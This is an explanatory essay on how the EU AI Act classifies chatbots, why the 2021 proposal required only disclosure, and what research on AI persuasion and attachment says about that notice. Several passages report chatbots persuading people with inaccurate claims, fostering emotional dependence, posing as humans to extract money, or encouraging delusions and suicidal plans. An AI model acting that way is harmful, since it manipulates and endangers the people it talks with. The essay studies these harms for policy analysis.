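# How AI laws classified chatbots, and the limits of fixed risk tiers

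## How a risk-tier law sorts AI systems

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a European Union regulation that places duties on the companies and public bodies that build or use AI systems. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its last duties will start to apply in August 2028. It is the best-known risk-tier law, a law that assigns each AI system to a legal category, or risk tier, that determines which duties apply. The Act has four tiers. The first is a short list of banned practices. The second covers high-risk systems, such as software that scores exams, and carries heavy duties. The third includes most chatbots, and its main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. The fourth covers everything else and carries almost no duties.

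### Why duties follow risk

A single set of rules for all AI would be too strict for a video game or dangerously lax for software that helps run a power grid. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, the legal scholar Teichmann traces the Act's risk tiers to two principles of EU law. The precautionary principle, which lets lawmakers act against a severe harm before the science is certain, explains the bans. The principle of proportionality, which forbids a law from going further than its aim requires, explains why the Act leaves many systems alone. For the high-risk tier, Teichmann borrows a rule from industrial safety: a risk is tolerable only once the maker has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable, meaning that the effort and expense of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. On this reading, a company should not release a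 system if it cannot reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

The Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Sorting a particular system mostly doesn't require estimating its risk, because lawmakers did this in advance for whole classes of use and wrote the results down as lists. Calculating the risk of each system would be hard, since the Act also covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, for which, as Teichmann points out, it gives no numerical threshold. With the lists, a company can look up its tier, which is cheap and fairly predictable. But the lists include only the dangers that lawmakers expected when they wrote them.

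### A product-safety law for software

The AI Act's procedure for high-risk systems comes from EU product-safety law, which covers goods such as medical devices and industrial machines. Under that law, a manufacturer states what a product is for, checks it against the legal requirements for that use, puts the CE mark on it and may then sell it across the EU. For riskier goods, an outside body does the checking. National authorities monitor products after they go on sale. The AI Act keeps nearly all of this, including the CE mark. It also keeps harmonised standards, which are technical documents from the European standards bodies. A company that follows them is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note with updates to October 2026, reports that the standards missed two deadlines in 2025 and that only one, on quality management, is finished. The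 delay is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026.

Like product law, the AI Act assesses a product before its sale and for a stated use, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. This approach suits an industrial press, which will do roughly the same job in ten years as on the day of delivery and, unlike a chatbot, won't be used for unrelated tasks such as giving advice about a divorce.

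The Act applies this scheme to software through three definitions. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges money. The deployer is an organisation or professional who uses the system in their own work. A person chatting with a bot at home is neither a provider nor a deployer. The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in the system's instructions, marketing and technical documents. The Act distinguishes this from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from ordinary human behaviour. Providers of high-risk systems must plan for such misuse, but on the face of the text it does not make a system high-risk.

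A company thus writes the documents that determine its system's tier, even though it would gain from a lighter one. To limit abuse, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk tier by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms of service while promoting them in its advertising. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost any use and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose will count as including them, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Taken literally, this would make any general assistant high-risk if its maker advertises it without limits. It would also bring the meaning of "intended" much closer to "foreseeable". It is uncertain whether courts would accept that reading, because Commission guidelines do not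 bind judges and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### The questions in order

The risk tiers apply only to AI systems, meaning software that infers from its input how to produce an output. The Act excludes programs that only carry out rules that people wrote in full.

The AI Act prohibits selling or using AI systems for certain practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page lists nine prohibitions, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth took effect in December 2026 and covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. This ban departs from the Act's usual focus on a system's intended purpose. Under the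 European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, a provider breaks the ban if it intends the system to produce such material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards.

*Is the system high-risk?* There are two ways to become so. A system may be a safety component of a product that EU product law already regulates, or be such a product itself, provided that the law requires an outside body to assess the product; the AI in a surgical robot is the usual example. Since the 2026 amendment, software that merely adds convenience or assists the user does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Alternatively, the system may have a use that appears in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list has eight areas:

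- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Within each of these areas, only the specific uses that the annex names count. A provider may exempt a system with a listed use if it can show that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted.

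Most of the work the Act requires concerns high-risk systems. The provider must run a risk-management process, control the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, design the system so that people can oversee it, and make it accurate and secure. Before release, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets these requirements. After release, it must collect evidence about the system in use and act on it, which is called post-market monitoring. Deployers also have duties, such as telling people when a high-risk system helps to make a decision about them. These duties will take effect on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

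*Does the system talk to people or generate content?* This is the disclosure tier, which the Commission also calls "limited risk". Article 50 of the Act contains four duties, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out who owes each of them:

| What the system does | Who has the duty | The duty |
|---|---|---|
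| Interacts directly with people | Provider | Build it so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious |
| Generates text, images, audio or video | Provider | Mark the output so that machines can detect its origin |
| Recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric data | Deployer | Tell the people exposed to it |
| Produces deep fakes, or text to inform the public | Deployer | Disclose that the content is artificial |

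People must receive this information by their first contact with the system or its output. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI* says the duties have applied since 2 August 2026, with four more months for some generators that were already on sale. It gives the maximum fine for a breach as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Systems in this tier need no assessment before release, and Article 50 sets no requirement for the quality or safety of what a chatbot tells its users.

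An AI system is minimal-risk if none of the higher tiers applies. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) put the vast majority of AI systems in this tier and describe them as free of any requirement. That is a slight overstatement, because providers and deployers of all AI systems must take some measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

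A system can fall into more than one tier, because the disclosure duties apply in addition to the rules of the other tiers. The Commission's drawing of the tiers as a pyramid obscures this by suggesting that each system sits on exactly one level. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk and must also identify itself as a machine, and a system that meets the disclosure duties in Article 50 may still be banned. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and underlie many products. These rules depend on what a model can do rather than its intended purpose.

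### Scripted and language-model chatbots

The word "chatbot" covers two different kinds of system. A scripted chatbot follows rules: if the customer presses "returns" or types "refund", the program shows the reply somebody wrote for that case. Its author can read every sentence it can produce, and it cannot leave its subject. If people wrote all the rules, it may not be an AI system under the Act. Many bots fall between the two kinds, using a trained component to guess what the customer wants and then showing a human-written answer. A chatbot built on a large language model composes each reply afresh by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word, which its developer trained the model to do on a large amount of text. This training gives the model general abilities. The same model that explains a refund policy can also draft a contract, discuss a rash or keep a lonely person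 company, without anyone having added those functions. A company can narrow what the chatbot does with instructions and filters, but these are added on top of the model and do not always work. In that sense the system has no single purpose of its own, only the one the provider's documents give it, and it can do many other things.

### Three systems sorted

A spam filter is legally an AI system. It learns patterns from emails that people have labelled as spam or not spam, then uses them to classify new ones. The European Commission uses it as a typical example of machine learning. None of the bans cover it, and Annex III does not mention it. It does not converse with anyone, and the Commission's transparency guidelines exclude it by name from the systems that interact with people. It is minimal-risk because its use appears on no list, regardless of how often it filters out an important email.

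A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk because of its purpose. Annex III lists the recruitment and selection of people, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates. In its draft chapter on Annex III, the European Commission says such a program is high-risk even when a recruiter makes the final choice, because human involvement does not change the system's purpose and a ranking shapes the decision even when the recruiter is free to ignore it. According to the same chapter, a tool that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has already set can qualify for the exemption for narrow procedural tasks, but it is high-risk if it chooses the necessary qualifications itself.

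The shop's customer-service bot, if it runs on a language model, belongs to the disclosure tier because it talks directly with people and answering questions about deliveries is not a use listed in Annex III. Small changes in the facts would change how the Act treats it. The Act would not cover the bot if it followed a purely rule-based script. If the model only drafted replies, and employees properly reviewed and sent them, the duty to tell people they are dealing with a machine would not apply. If the shop started using the same bot to screen applicants for jobs in its stores, it would change the bot's intended purpose and, under Article 25, take on all the duties of a provider of a high-risk system. The original vendor would no longer be the provider of that system, and would not have to hand over its documentation if it had clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a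 high-risk system.

A label based on stated use fits the spam filter and the ranking program fairly well, because neither can do much besides what its maker sells it for. The shop's bot can do more than its stated use, and may well answer a customer who asks about chest pain. It still remains in the disclosure tier as long as the shop and its vendor present it as a bot for deliveries.

### Three separate questions

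Judging how the Act treats chatbots involves three questions that are easily confused. The first is whether the 2021 classification was right, given what chatbots were then and what lawmakers could have known about later ones. The answer depends on evidence from before the proposal, and later harms matter only to the extent that someone could have foreseen them. The second is whether a classification stays right after a provider replaces the model under a product or users find another use for it. A tier can be correct at release and wrong a year later without anyone having made a mistake. The third is whether a tier can be corrected under the law when it no longer fits. The Commission must review the high-risk uses in Annex III every year and can add to them without a new act of parliament, but the list of systems with disclosure duties, which includes most chatbots, is reviewed every four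 years.

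## Why the 2021 proposal asked chatbots only for disclosure

The European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021, along with an impact assessment, which described the problem, compared possible laws and justified the choice among them. These documents make it fairly clear that the Commission's fear about chatbots was that people might mistake them for humans. The Commission gave much less attention to what a chatbot might tell people who knew it was a machine.

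### The duty and the harm behind it

In its *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal, the European Commission promised "only very limited transparency obligations" for systems outside the high-risk tier, such as telling people that they are interacting with AI. Article 52 of the proposal required providers to ensure that people were told this unless it was obvious, and Article 50 of the final Act contains nearly the same rule. The recital behind Article 52, which gives reasons but creates no duties, named the risks as impersonation and deception. The law-firm guide *Regulating Chatbots and Deepfakes under the EU AI Act* gives the same two risks as the reason for the final version.

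The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) gives the fuller argument. It treated mistaking a machine for a person as a possible injury to human dignity, the right of every person to be respected as a human being and not treated as an object. It identified chatbots and deep fakes as two situations in which people might be deceived and existing law did not help effectively, and it proposed a duty to inform people in each. The Commission also considered requiring notices for people subject to fully automated decisions or micro-targeting, but dropped the idea because other laws, some of them still proposals, dealt with those cases.

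The disclosure tier therefore began as a way to fill a gap in the law on deception. Its usual name, "limited risk", can mislead, because the Commission's case for the duty includes no estimate of how often or how badly chatbots harm people. Enforcement was also to be light, with authorities checking for the notice only after a system was on the market.

### What the Commission knew about conversation

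Between February and June 2020 the European Commission consulted the public on its White Paper on AI, an earlier policy document, and received 1,215 contributions. It reported the answers mainly under safety, discrimination, other fundamental rights and the use of face recognition in public places. Discrimination was an important concern for 89% of respondents and safety for 83%. The consultation also asked whether new requirements should apply only to high-risk systems, which mattered more for chatbots because this limit would mean light treatment for all other systems. Fewer than half (42.5%) agreed with the limit, while 30.6% had doubts. Small and medium-sized companies favoured it by 51% to 21%, but more civil-society organisations opposed it than supported it, and several organisations warned against loopholes for low-risk systems.

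Officials had some evidence that conversation itself could cause harm. In the impact assessment's section on manipulation, they wrote that companies could design toys and personal assistants to influence people without their awareness, and that children might be manipulated even by techniques that were not hidden. Their sources included an experiment on whether a group of robots could exert peer pressure (children conformed, adults resisted), magazine articles about manipulation by digital assistants, and a UNICEF piece from August 2020 about chatbots that answer children's private questions. They expected such uses and risks to increase. In a passage on security, they also noted that an attacker who corrupts a chatbot's training data could make it disclose sensitive information or behave inappropriately. A purely scripted bot has no training data to corrupt, so officials evidently knew that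 some chatbots learned from data.

These passages weaken the claim that nobody in Brussels imagined anything worse than a customer mistaking a chatbot for a human clerk. But they are limited evidence, since the UNICEF piece appears in a single footnote, and the discussion of manipulation led to a narrow ban on certain practices and added no further duty for chatbots in general.

Officials barely mentioned large language models. In one footnote, they stated that most AI systems were, for now, rule-based. They mentioned once that advanced models work with billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but only to argue that companies need a large single market to grow. In the chapters on the problem and the options, they never discussed what such models could do with language.

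OpenAI, an American AI company, released GPT-3 in mid-2020, at first to a limited group of developers. This language model had 175 billion parameters and could write fluent text on almost any subject from a short prompt, without separate training for each task. The consultation was closing at about the same time, so respondents had little chance to consider the model. The Commission had more time, as it submitted a first draft of the impact assessment for internal review in November 2020 and published the final version in April 2021, about ten months after GPT-3 was released.

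### The options on the table

The European Commission compared five designs for the law. For an ordinary customer-service chatbot they would have meant the following:

| Option | Design | Duties for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A voluntary EU label for trustworthy AI | None, unless the provider joined the scheme |
| 2 | Separate laws for particular sectors and uses | Tell people that it is AI |
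| 3 | One law, with heavy duties for high-risk systems | Tell people that it is AI |
| 3+ | Option 3 plus voluntary codes of conduct for other systems | Tell people that it is AI, and follow a code if the provider chose to |
| 4 | One law, with the same heavy duties for every AI system | All the duties of a high-risk system |

The Commission chose option 3+, under which an industry association could write a code with stricter demands for chatbots. No company had to adopt a code, but one that falsely claimed to follow it would commit an unfair commercial practice.

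None of the five options included duties for chatbots that went beyond a notice but stopped short of the full set of high-risk duties. Officials could have considered, for example, a duty to test chatbots for dangerous advice or to record the harm that users reported. Because they did not, the comparison made disclosure look like the only moderate choice. Option 4 was easy to reject because it would have treated a spam filter like software that selects job applicants.

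The Commission also considered replacing the list of high-risk systems with general criteria that each provider would use to assess its own system. Officials acknowledged that this would be more dynamic and might catch high-risk uses that their own assessment had missed. They reasonably decided against it because companies would face more uncertainty and expense in working out whether the rules applied to them.

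The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the European Commission body that examines impact assessments, had pressed the drafters on this subject. The Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) contains both of the Board's verdicts. The first, from a December 2020 meeting, was negative. The Board found that the draft did not make clear how the new law would interact with planned liability rules, described the legal form of the options but not their precise content, and left the costs unclear. It asked how anyone could reliably identify high risks in systems that are complex, keep adapting and behave unpredictably, and how a changing list of high-risk products could be compatible with legal certainty.

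The Board approved a revised draft in March 2021 but still complained that the cost figures lacked sources. Neither of its opinions mentions chatbots. In the final version, the Commission responded with criteria for the high-risk list and a power to amend the list, subject to a new impact assessment and a transition period before each change. This answered the Board's question about legal certainty better than its question about systems that adapt, because the criteria still apply only to uses that somebody has already identified.

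### Which explanation fits

The design of the high-risk list explains most of the decision. In the proposal itself, the European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), Article 7 sets out what to consider before adding a use to the list. The criteria include:

- how far people depend on the outcome, in particular because they cannot reasonably opt out of it
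- how easily the outcome can be reversed
- whether reports to national authorities document harm or serious concern
- whether existing law offers redress or prevents the harm

These criteria suit software that helps to decide something about a person. A job applicant cannot opt out of an employer's ranking program and may never learn that it exists, whereas a customer who dislikes a shop's chatbot can close it and phone the shop. A chatbot of 2021 would have scored low on most of the criteria. The number of people it could affect, and whether they were vulnerable because of their age or a lack of knowledge, could have counted against it, but these two criteria would have mattered little without documented injuries.

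Organisations that wanted a stricter law had similar priorities. In October 2020 the European Parliament drew up its own list of high-risk uses, which included recruitment, grading students, loans and medical treatment. More than 60 non-governmental organisations asked for bans, and the European Commission mentions their demands on predictive policing, welfare benefits and border control. Neither the Parliament's list nor the demands the Commission describes concerned conversation, so the Commission was not going against its critics' advice when it proposed only disclosure rules for chatbots.

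The Commission kept the default low because of cost. It promised in the memorandum to impose only the minimum necessary requirements, and it was worried about small companies. Its estimates, attached to the Board's opinion, put the initial cost of compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 per application, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Those sums would have been significant for a small vendor of customer-service bots. Cost is a good reason to reject option 4, but it does not explain why officials considered nothing in between. A duty to log complaints, for example, would presumably have cost far less.

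The prevalence of scripted chatbots at the time only partly explains why a notice seemed to be enough. The Commission believed that most AI followed rules, and its proposed definition of AI was broader than the final one. Schaake (2021), in *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act*, noted that it covered logic- and knowledge-based programs and statistical methods as well as machine learning. Article 52 would thus have applied to many bots whose every answer a person had written, and a notice is about as much as a law can usefully require of such a bot. But Article 52 did not distinguish these bots from chatbots that learned from data, which the Commission also knew about, so the prevalence of scripts does not show that officials thought every chatbot had one.

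Product law had the least influence on the original classification, but it made chatbots hard to move out of the disclosure tier later. It requires a stated purpose, and most chatbots in 2021 had one, such as answering questions about deliveries. The requirement becomes a problem when a provider offers a system for conversation about anything. Under Article 7, the Commission could add a use only if it fell within one of the eight areas of Annex III, and general conversation falls within none of them.

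### Why the manipulation ban did not reach ordinary chatbots

The proposal also banned two kinds of manipulation. Broader bans could have made up for the light disclosure tier. Article 5 prohibited AI systems that use subliminal techniques, which influence people without their conscious awareness, and systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a specific group due to age or physical or mental disability. Both bans applied only if the system did this "in order to" materially distort someone's behaviour and the distortion caused, or was likely to cause, physical or psychological harm.

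An ordinary chatbot would meet few of the ban's conditions. Users can see its words on the screen. Its maker usually wants it to answer questions or keep customers, but the ban applies only if the maker intends to distort people's behaviour. Being lonely, grieving or in debt does not put an adult in a protected group. If a chatbot talked people into wasting their money, the loss alone would not count as physical or psychological harm.

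The Commission's own examples suggest that it had unusual products in mind. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, report two from its briefings: an inaudible sound in lorry cabs that pushes drivers to work for longer than is safe, and a doll with a voice assistant that encourages a child to take on increasingly dangerous challenges as if they were a game. They thought both bordered on the fantastical. The doll looks less fantastical now. It is also a conversational system, so the Commission had recognised that a machine could endanger a child by talking. But the ban covered this danger only where someone had built or used the system to cause it, which left out products whose conversations became harmful without anyone intending it.

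The proposal's narrow scope was partly deliberate. The European Commission had considered banning other manipulative practices, such as exploitative profiling and the micro-targeting of voters and consumers, but decided to leave them to data-protection law, consumer law and the Digital Services Act, then a separate proposal about online services. Those laws could cover some harmful conduct by a chatbot's provider, such as misleading sales talk, but officials did not examine how well they would apply to a long personal exchange between a chatbot and one user.

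Later work on chatbots concerns a danger that neither Article 5 nor Article 52 was written for. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that giving language-model chatbots human faces, names and personalities can create the illusion of an intimate relationship, which makes them more capable of manipulation. The Article 52 notice only tells people that they are dealing with software, and a person may know that and still feel close to the chatbot.

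### The objections of 2021

Of the criticisms published that year, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's came closest to anticipating the later difficulties with chatbots. They objected first to the harm requirement in the manipulation bans, arguing that harm can accumulate without any single event serious enough to cross a legal threshold. They compared this with the law on partner violence, which increasingly considers patterns of control over time because looking for separate assaults misses much of the abuse. They pointed in particular to concerns about products whose success is measured by how long people stay engaged, and about their effects on children.

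Their other main objection was that a company could get around the ban. Few vendors would admit that they intend to manipulate anyone. A vendor could also sell a general-purpose system, leave the customer to configure it for manipulation, and then deny any such intention. They added that the bans did little beyond existing consumer law, which already prohibits commercial practices that materially distort people's economic behaviour, and concluded that the practical effect might be small. This part of the article was about recommendation systems, dating apps and AI sold as an online service. General-purpose chatbots would later fit the loophole they described, but they did not predict this.

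They also worried that the Act would prevent EU countries from passing legitimate AI rules of their own. This matters for the lighter tiers, where a national parliament might otherwise fill a gap the EU had left. The European Commission saw that restriction as an advantage, because it wanted companies to be able to sell most systems outside the high-risk tier throughout the single market without facing different national rules.

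The wider debate was about matters other than chatbots. Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, described the reactions in June 2021 as mixed. Some organisations disliked the exceptions that let the police use face recognition, and others thought the proposal did too little for European innovation. In the main text of Schaake's briefing, chatbots appear in a single sentence, with deep fakes, as systems that would have to follow transparency rules.

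In the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a working paper from November, Italy asked whether providers should judge "reasonably foreseeable misuse" only by the technology available or also by ordinary progress. The answer matters greatly for chatbots, because a provider who considers only today's model will foresee fewer misuses than one who expects a better model next year. Italy also asked who would clarify what counts as a substantial modification. None of the criticisms described here included a demand to put chatbots in a heavier tier. Lawmakers took up general-purpose models in later drafts.

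### How far the Commission could have known

There were good reasons to require only disclosure for chatbots in 2021. The chatbots that most people met were narrow and often unhelpful, and anyone could stop using them. The most distinctive risk was that people would mistake them for humans, and the European Commission proposed a remedy that would cost companies little, which was to tell users they were dealing with a machine. If a company used a chatbot for a purpose on the high-risk list, such as interviewing job applicants, the heavier duties applied. Data-protection and consumer law also continued to apply. The Commission admitted that robust evidence of harm from AI in general was scarce, and for chatbots it had little beyond a few articles and experiments. With so little evidence, imposing the full high-risk duties on every chatbot would have been hard to justify. ChatGPT, which brought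 general-purpose chatbots to a mass public, did not appear until November 2022.

But the proposal is better judged against the chatbots that officials could have foreseen than against those that existed in April 2021. Officials expected the technical standards to take another three to four years, about as long as the law would need to pass and begin to apply, so they were writing rules for the market of 2024 or 2025. In its memorandum, the European Commission also said that the law should respond to concerns that "can reasonably be anticipated in the near future". By then GPT-3 had shown that one model could converse on almost any subject. Predicting how quickly hundreds of millions of people would start using such models would have taken unusual foresight, but it was much easier to expect that companies would build better chatbots with them. It was also easier to expect that some users would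 be children with private questions, since UNICEF had already written about that and the Commission had cited it.

The European Commission arguably chose a defensible tier for chatbots but did too little to prepare for being wrong. It could have included a modest duty to record and report serious harm without foreseeing ChatGPT. The proposal required only providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release and report serious incidents, so the provider of an ordinary chatbot did not have to collect evidence of harm. Yet documented harm was one of the main factors the Commission was supposed to consider before adding a use to the high-risk list. For chatbots, that evidence would have to come from complaints, journalists, researchers and lawsuits.

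## What telling users "this is a machine" does and does not prevent

Since 2021, evidence about harmful conversations with chatbots has come from experiments, OpenAI's monitoring of its users and lawsuits by bereaved parents. Most of it concerns people who knew, or had every reason to know, that they were talking to software, but the European Commission had proposed the disclosure duty for people who did not know.

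### What Article 50 requires

Article 50(1) requires providers of systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, makes an exception where this is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person in the circumstances.

The European Commission interprets the exception narrowly in its July 2026 guidelines. A provider must consider everyone who is likely to use the system, including people outside its target market, and ask whether an average member of that audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with an AI. A coding assistant available only to professional developers and a computer-controlled character in a single-player game both pass this test. A chatbot open to the general public does not, because its users include children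 and people who know little about AI. Providers cannot rely on general awareness of chatbots, since people who know that chatbots exist may still fail to recognise one. A separate exception covers systems that a law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, such as an undercover AI agent.

The notice has to reach people where they use the system. A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is calling the chatbot an "assistant" or mentioning that it uses large language models. One prominent notice before the first exchange will usually do. The Commission thinks repeated reminders are likely to be necessary for companion chatbots, which sustain a personal relationship with the user, and for systems that talk to children, people in distress or people seeking health or financial advice. A chatbot must also identify itself as AI when a user asks or seems confused about it.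 These details are the Commission's non-binding interpretation of a much shorter text. The law firm Orrick's guide, *EU AI Act* (2026), notes that the accompanying code of practice is voluntary and that following it does not conclusively prove compliance.

In 2021, the Commission justified the duty by pointing to the risks of impersonation and deception. It now also says the notice should help people avoid relying too much on a system and adjust how far they trust it. This assumes that people respond differently to a machine once they know it is one, which researchers can test.

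### Harms that depend on mistaken identity

One way to sort the reported harms is by whether each would still have happened if the person had known from the first message that they were talking to software.

| Harm | Would it still happen if the person knew? |
|---|---|
| A bot poses as a bank employee or a lover to get money | Mostly not |
| A bot claims to be a human therapist | Mostly not, if the person believes the notice and not the bot |
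| A bot talks someone into a political opinion | Yes, unless people discount arguments from machines |
| A bot gives wrong medical or legal advice | Yes, unless people check a machine's advice more carefully |
| A user becomes emotionally dependent on a bot | Yes, unless the knowledge keeps the user at a distance |
| A bot encourages a delusion or a suicidal plan | Yes, unless the user gives its replies less weight |

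A notice removes the false belief that makes the first two harms possible. Its main weakness is that the people most likely to cause these harms won't comply, since a swindler has no reason to leave the notice in place. A notice can help with the other four harms only if it makes people more cautious.

### Whether a label weakens an argument

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this caution on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read one message, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, in favour of a policy such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model had written the message, told another that a human policy expert had, and told the third nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

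Support rose by 9.74 points on average, and the AI label made no significant difference. Compared with no label, it changed the effect by 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values compatible with the data) from −1.73 to 1.96. These results are hard to reconcile with a label that removes more than about a fifth of the message's effect. Almost 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, so the result isn't explained by people overlooking or doubting it. The message was noticeably less persuasive with the AI label than with the human one only among older participants.

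The experiment is an imperfect test of Article 50(1). Participants read a single message and could not reply, and the label "expert AI model" is more flattering than the plain notice the Act requires. The researchers also chose little-known policies, on which opinions move easily. That made a difference between labels easier to detect, but the experiment does not show how people would react on subjects they care about.

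Other studies have found that people rate messages lower when they come from AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes several. In one, participants judged arguments labelled as AI significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human. In another, people disliked vaccine messages that they believed came from AI and preferred to hear from health authorities. But as Gallegos and colleagues point out, people's judgements of a message do not necessarily match how much it changes their minds. Their own study measured the change in opinion directly, so it is the better evidence on persuasion.

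### Persuasion in conversation

People who have been told they might talk to an AI can still be persuaded by it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The consent form told participants that they might talk to an AI model. The model argued for a fixed position, usually for about seven turns and nine minutes. With GPT-4o, the conversation shifted opinions 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model, and between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. The experiments had no unwarned group for comparison, so they can't show whether the warning made any difference.

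The researchers also compared how much a model's persuasiveness depended on its size, measured by the amount of computation used in training, and on post-training, the later stage in which a developer adjusts how the model behaves. A tenfold increase in computation was associated with a gain of 1.59 percentage points. Two versions of GPT-4o with different post-training, which the researchers treated as equal in size, differed by 3.50 points, slightly more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computation. Post-training can also make small models persuasive. The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. This raised a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, which matched a much larger commercial one. A provider could therefore make a chatbot considerably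 more persuasive without changing the notice.

The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the settings that made them more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Fact-checking rated about 30% of claims as inaccurate in the conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, compared with 16% on average. The false claims seem to have been a by-product, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. Telling users that they are talking to a machine does not help them work out which of its claims are false.

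*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer set of experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. When participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, a conversation with AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for a conversation with a canvasser.

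Participants in the 2026 experiments did not know whether their partner was human, so the results do not measure the effect of a notice. One comparison still suggests that the AI models were not persuasive because they seemed human. When the researchers made some models write at human speed and in messages of human length, participants rated them as more human-like, but the models lost their advantage over the best-prepared debaters. If seeming human had made the models persuasive, the slower ones should have been at least as persuasive as the others. The evidence is indirect because the change also cut the number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12, which the researchers think is why the advantage disappeared.

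These studies show what a model can do when it is instructed to persuade and the listener is paid to stay. They do not show that ordinary chatbots behave this way, or that many people would sit through such a conversation at home. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when participants were contacted again five to ten months later. Persuasion is not always harmful, since earlier experiments used the same kind of conversation to talk people out of conspiracy theories.

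### Attachment to a known machine

Emotional dependence is harder for the disclosure duty to prevent, because a user can feel close to a chatbot without believing anything false about it. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), researchers at MIT and OpenAI, reported the best-known trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. All 981 participants knew they were using ChatGPT. The researchers asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

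People who used the chatbot longer each day were lonelier at the end, spent less time with other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to chat, so this result is a correlation. Someone having a bad month may both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more.

The randomised comparisons are better evidence of cause, and their effects were small. Voice users ended about a tenth of a point less dependent than text users on a five-point scale, although this advantage shrank with heavy use. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than freely chosen ones did, but also slightly less dependent. Average loneliness fell a little over the month, but every participant had a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the season, was responsible. Average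 use was only about five minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the chatbot's manner. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to produce five versions from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Each of 2,028 British adults then talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones had these effects, mostly on scales from 0 to 100:

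- Sadness when conversations ended rose by 6.0 points.
- The wish to seek AI companionship in future rose by 5.8 points.
- Emotional and social health did not measurably change.

Attachment was strongest with moderate warmth, and the most effusive version put people off. The researchers were particularly concerned about participants who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependence, though they did not diagnose anyone with an addiction. They found this pattern in 23% of participants and estimated that it would appear in one extra person for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one. Because they assigned the versions at random, they can attribute these differences to the chatbot's manner.

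The same trial shows a limit of disclosure that the Commission did not discuss in 2021. After a month with a warm version, participants rated AI 11 points higher on seeming conscious and 4.9 points higher on actually being conscious, although most still thought it was not. Users can learn from a notice that they are talking to a machine, but not whether a machine can care about them, and the warm versions changed people's views on such questions.

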